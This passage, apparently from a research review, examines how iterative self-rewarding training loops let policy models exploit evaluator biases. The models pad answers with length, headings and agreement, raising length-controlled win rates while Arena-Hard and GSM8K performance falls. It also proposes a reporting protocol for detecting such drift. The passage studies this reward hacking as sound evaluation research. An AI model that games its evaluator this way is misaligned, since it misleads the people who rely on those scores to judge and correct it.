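AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the evaluator would prefer the policy's answers if they were as long as the reference answers. It fits a regression that predicts the evaluator's choices partly from the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero. This removes much of the credit the evaluator gives for length alone.

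The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows both the value and the limits of this correction:

| | Start | One round | Three rounds, no penalty | Three rounds, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, characters | 1,376 | about 2,060 | about 5,600 | 2,045 |
| Raw win rate | 12.4% | 30.4% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 17.7% | 29.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 13.0% | 22.1% | 18.1% | 20.7% |
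| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.59 | 6.50 | 6.41 | 7.02 |

The length after one round comes from the run with the penalty, but the penalty began only in round 2. The paper's text gives the length-controlled win rate without the penalty as 12%, probably a mistake for the 12-point gap between the raw and length-controlled rates.

Without the penalty, the raw win rate would make the model look better than its reference, GPT-4 Turbo. Length control corrects this, but even the corrected rate rose by 16 points after the first round, while answers grew to nearly three times their first-round length. One sample answer gives six numbered points on why the moon is visible by day, confuses a lunar eclipse with an annular one, and adds a summary followed by more caveats. Over the same rounds, the Arena-Hard win rate fell by 4 points, so a reader who saw only length-controlled win rates would have wrongly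 concluded that the loop was working well.

If the policy's answers are nearly three times as long as the reference answers, few pairs have similar lengths, so the regression has to extrapolate to estimate which answer the evaluator would choose at equal length. Length control also corrects for only one feature, so a growing preference for lists, confident claims or agreement with the user can still raise the corrected rate. Because length control removes the policy's change in length from the score, papers need to report length separately.

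Comparing the raw and corrected rates can give a clue when length is missing. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports both rates and the length for six round-1 versions of Zephyr:

| Mean length, characters | 876 | 1,185 | 1,848 | 2,109 | 2,570 | 2,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw minus length-controlled win rate, points | −5.3 | −4.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 | +2.1 | +3.2 |

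The gap increases steadily with length. In the main Zephyr run, it was −1.4 points in round 1, −0.6 in round 2 and +1.3 in round 3. If this relationship held in later rounds, answers grew from 1,848 characters to about 2,000 and then 2,350. For Llama 3, the gap went from 0.7 to 3.4 to 5.6 points. The method rebalances its training pairs for length every round, so the correction would have failed to prevent this growth. These length estimates are rough because the gap also depends on the overall win rate and on which prompts get long answers.

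Scoring against an answer key is a useful check because it does not depend on an evaluator's taste. In the run with the length penalty, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 65.8% after round 3, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 50.5%. Liu and colleagues report the drop in accuracy. It shows that a model can lose substantial skill while its win rate improves, though it does not identify a bias.

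### What J-Zero's outside check adds

Chu and colleagues object to training a judge on its own rankings because this could strengthen its biases, so they rank the answers in each pair by how they were produced. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above an answer by the task writer, which was not trained to answer tasks. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above the solver's direct answer.

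Labels made this way can still be wrong, even though they don't depend on the judge's taste. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with most of the labels on assembled answers only from round 4 on. Without that check, the reasoning behind the labels would have seemed sound from the beginning. The check also used each round's current answers, which a fixed test set can't include.

The timing fits the frozen-judge comparison described earlier, in which the full system pulled ahead only after round 3. Updating the judge may have helped only once its training labels were mostly right. The two kinds of pair may also have compensated for each other, since Chu and colleagues describe them as reliable at different stages.

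An outside model cannot replace human raters, because it may share the bias being measured. Suppose the assembled and direct answers are equally good in every round, and the outside model always picks the longer one. If the assembled answer is longer in 20% of pairs in round 1 and 65% in round 4, agreement rises from 20% to 65% without any improvement in the labels. Human judgments on a few hundred of the same pairs, split by which answer is longer, would help rule this out.

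The check also tests only the labels, not what the judge learns from them. An assembled answer might have a heading for each subtask. Even if that answer is better, the judge could learn to reward headings, and the solver could then add them to answers that don't need them. Detecting this would require testing the judge for formatting bias after each round and counting the headings in the solver's answers.

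### Likely reasons for the gaps

The papers give some of the reasons for running only a few rounds of training. The DICE researchers saw performance fall in their third round and describe the lack of continued improvement as a known problem. Lin and colleagues stopped training once their benchmark scores levelled off, and other teams may do the same. With so few rounds, a bias that grows slowly would have little time to become visible.

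Lin and colleagues say human preference annotation is costly and becomes obsolete as models improve. Their method, like most of the others, is meant to reduce the need for it. A team building a loop to avoid human labels is probably less likely to have raters available to check every round.

Shen and colleagues reused one set of training settings across larger models because searching again would have been too expensive. DICE used an open model as the Arena-Hard evaluator to save money. Neither paper gives cost as the reason for not repeating runs with different random seeds, but cost is the most plausible explanation.

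Length probably gets more attention than other biases because of the benchmarks researchers use. AlpacaEval's leaderboard lists average length beside the win rate, so researchers who use it get a length figure without extra work. The leaderboard has no column for formatting, sycophancy or overconfidence. This explanation is an inference from what the papers report, and none of the authors describe choosing their measurements this way.

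### The authors' side

Most of these papers were written to show that a method improves a model, and a strong baseline and a standard benchmark are reasonable evidence for that claim. They were not meant to track how every bias changes. Several also report evidence against their own methods. Wu and colleagues reported that the meta-judge's biases grew, and the DICE researchers reported that their third round failed.

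Some papers state their limitations plainly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model for training rewards and another for evaluation needs deeper analysis. Liu and colleagues note that they used GPT-4 instead of human judges, and that long answers are not always verbose. Shen and colleagues argue that benchmark scores alone are not enough and that length exploitation deserves more research.

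A paper needs stronger evidence when it makes a claim about repetition itself. To show that iteration amplifies length exploitation, it needs to control for the amount of training. Chu and colleagues claim that updating the judge is the key driver of sustained improvement. They provide the frozen-judge run this claim requires, and repeated seeds would make the evidence stronger.

### A minimum report

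To tell persistence from amplification, a reader needs to know the bias after round 1, whether it grew in later rounds, how much it varies by chance, and whether better answers explain the growth. The following would be enough for a policy with one or two biases that a program can count, such as length:

| What to report | Human judgments | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature in the policy's answers, before training and after each of four rounds, in five independent runs | None | 20 |
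| The judge's bias on a fixed set of test pairs after each round | None | None extra |
| Human comparisons of round-1 and round-4 answers to the same prompts: 400 pairs, three raters each | 1,200 | None extra |
| Human preferences between current answers in round 4, compared with the first and last judges' verdicts: 870 pairs, three raters each | 2,610 | None extra |

At two minutes per judgment, the 3,810 judgments take 127 hours. The last row matters only if the judge changes between rounds. A team that wants to know whether updating the judge caused the growth can add five runs with a frozen judge. These can share round 1 with the main runs, so they add 15 rounds of training.

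Twenty rounds of training is not much more than these papers already do. The published results for Meta-Rewarding come from at least 14 rounds, counting the comparison arm and the trials of different length settings. Those rounds tested many variants once each, while the minimum report repeats one configuration five times.

With five runs, a team can detect only fairly large changes. If growth between rounds 1 and 4 varies across runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the team has an 80% chance of detecting average growth of about 7 points. A smaller average change would not establish persistence, so the report should give the confidence interval and state how much growth it does not rule out.

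The 400 comparisons use the method described earlier to test whether better quality explains the growth in length. If raters find a quarter of the pairs equally good, the difference in length can be measured on those 100 pairs. If the differences have a standard deviation of 150 words, their average has a standard error of 15 words, which is small enough to detect 70 words of padding.

The number of training steps, the number of pairs and any length control should stay the same in every round, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint should be set in advance. A team that can do only one run can still publish these settings and the model's answers to the same prompts after every round. Other researchers could then count words, headings or expressions of certainty, although they would need more runs to estimate how much of the change was due to chance.
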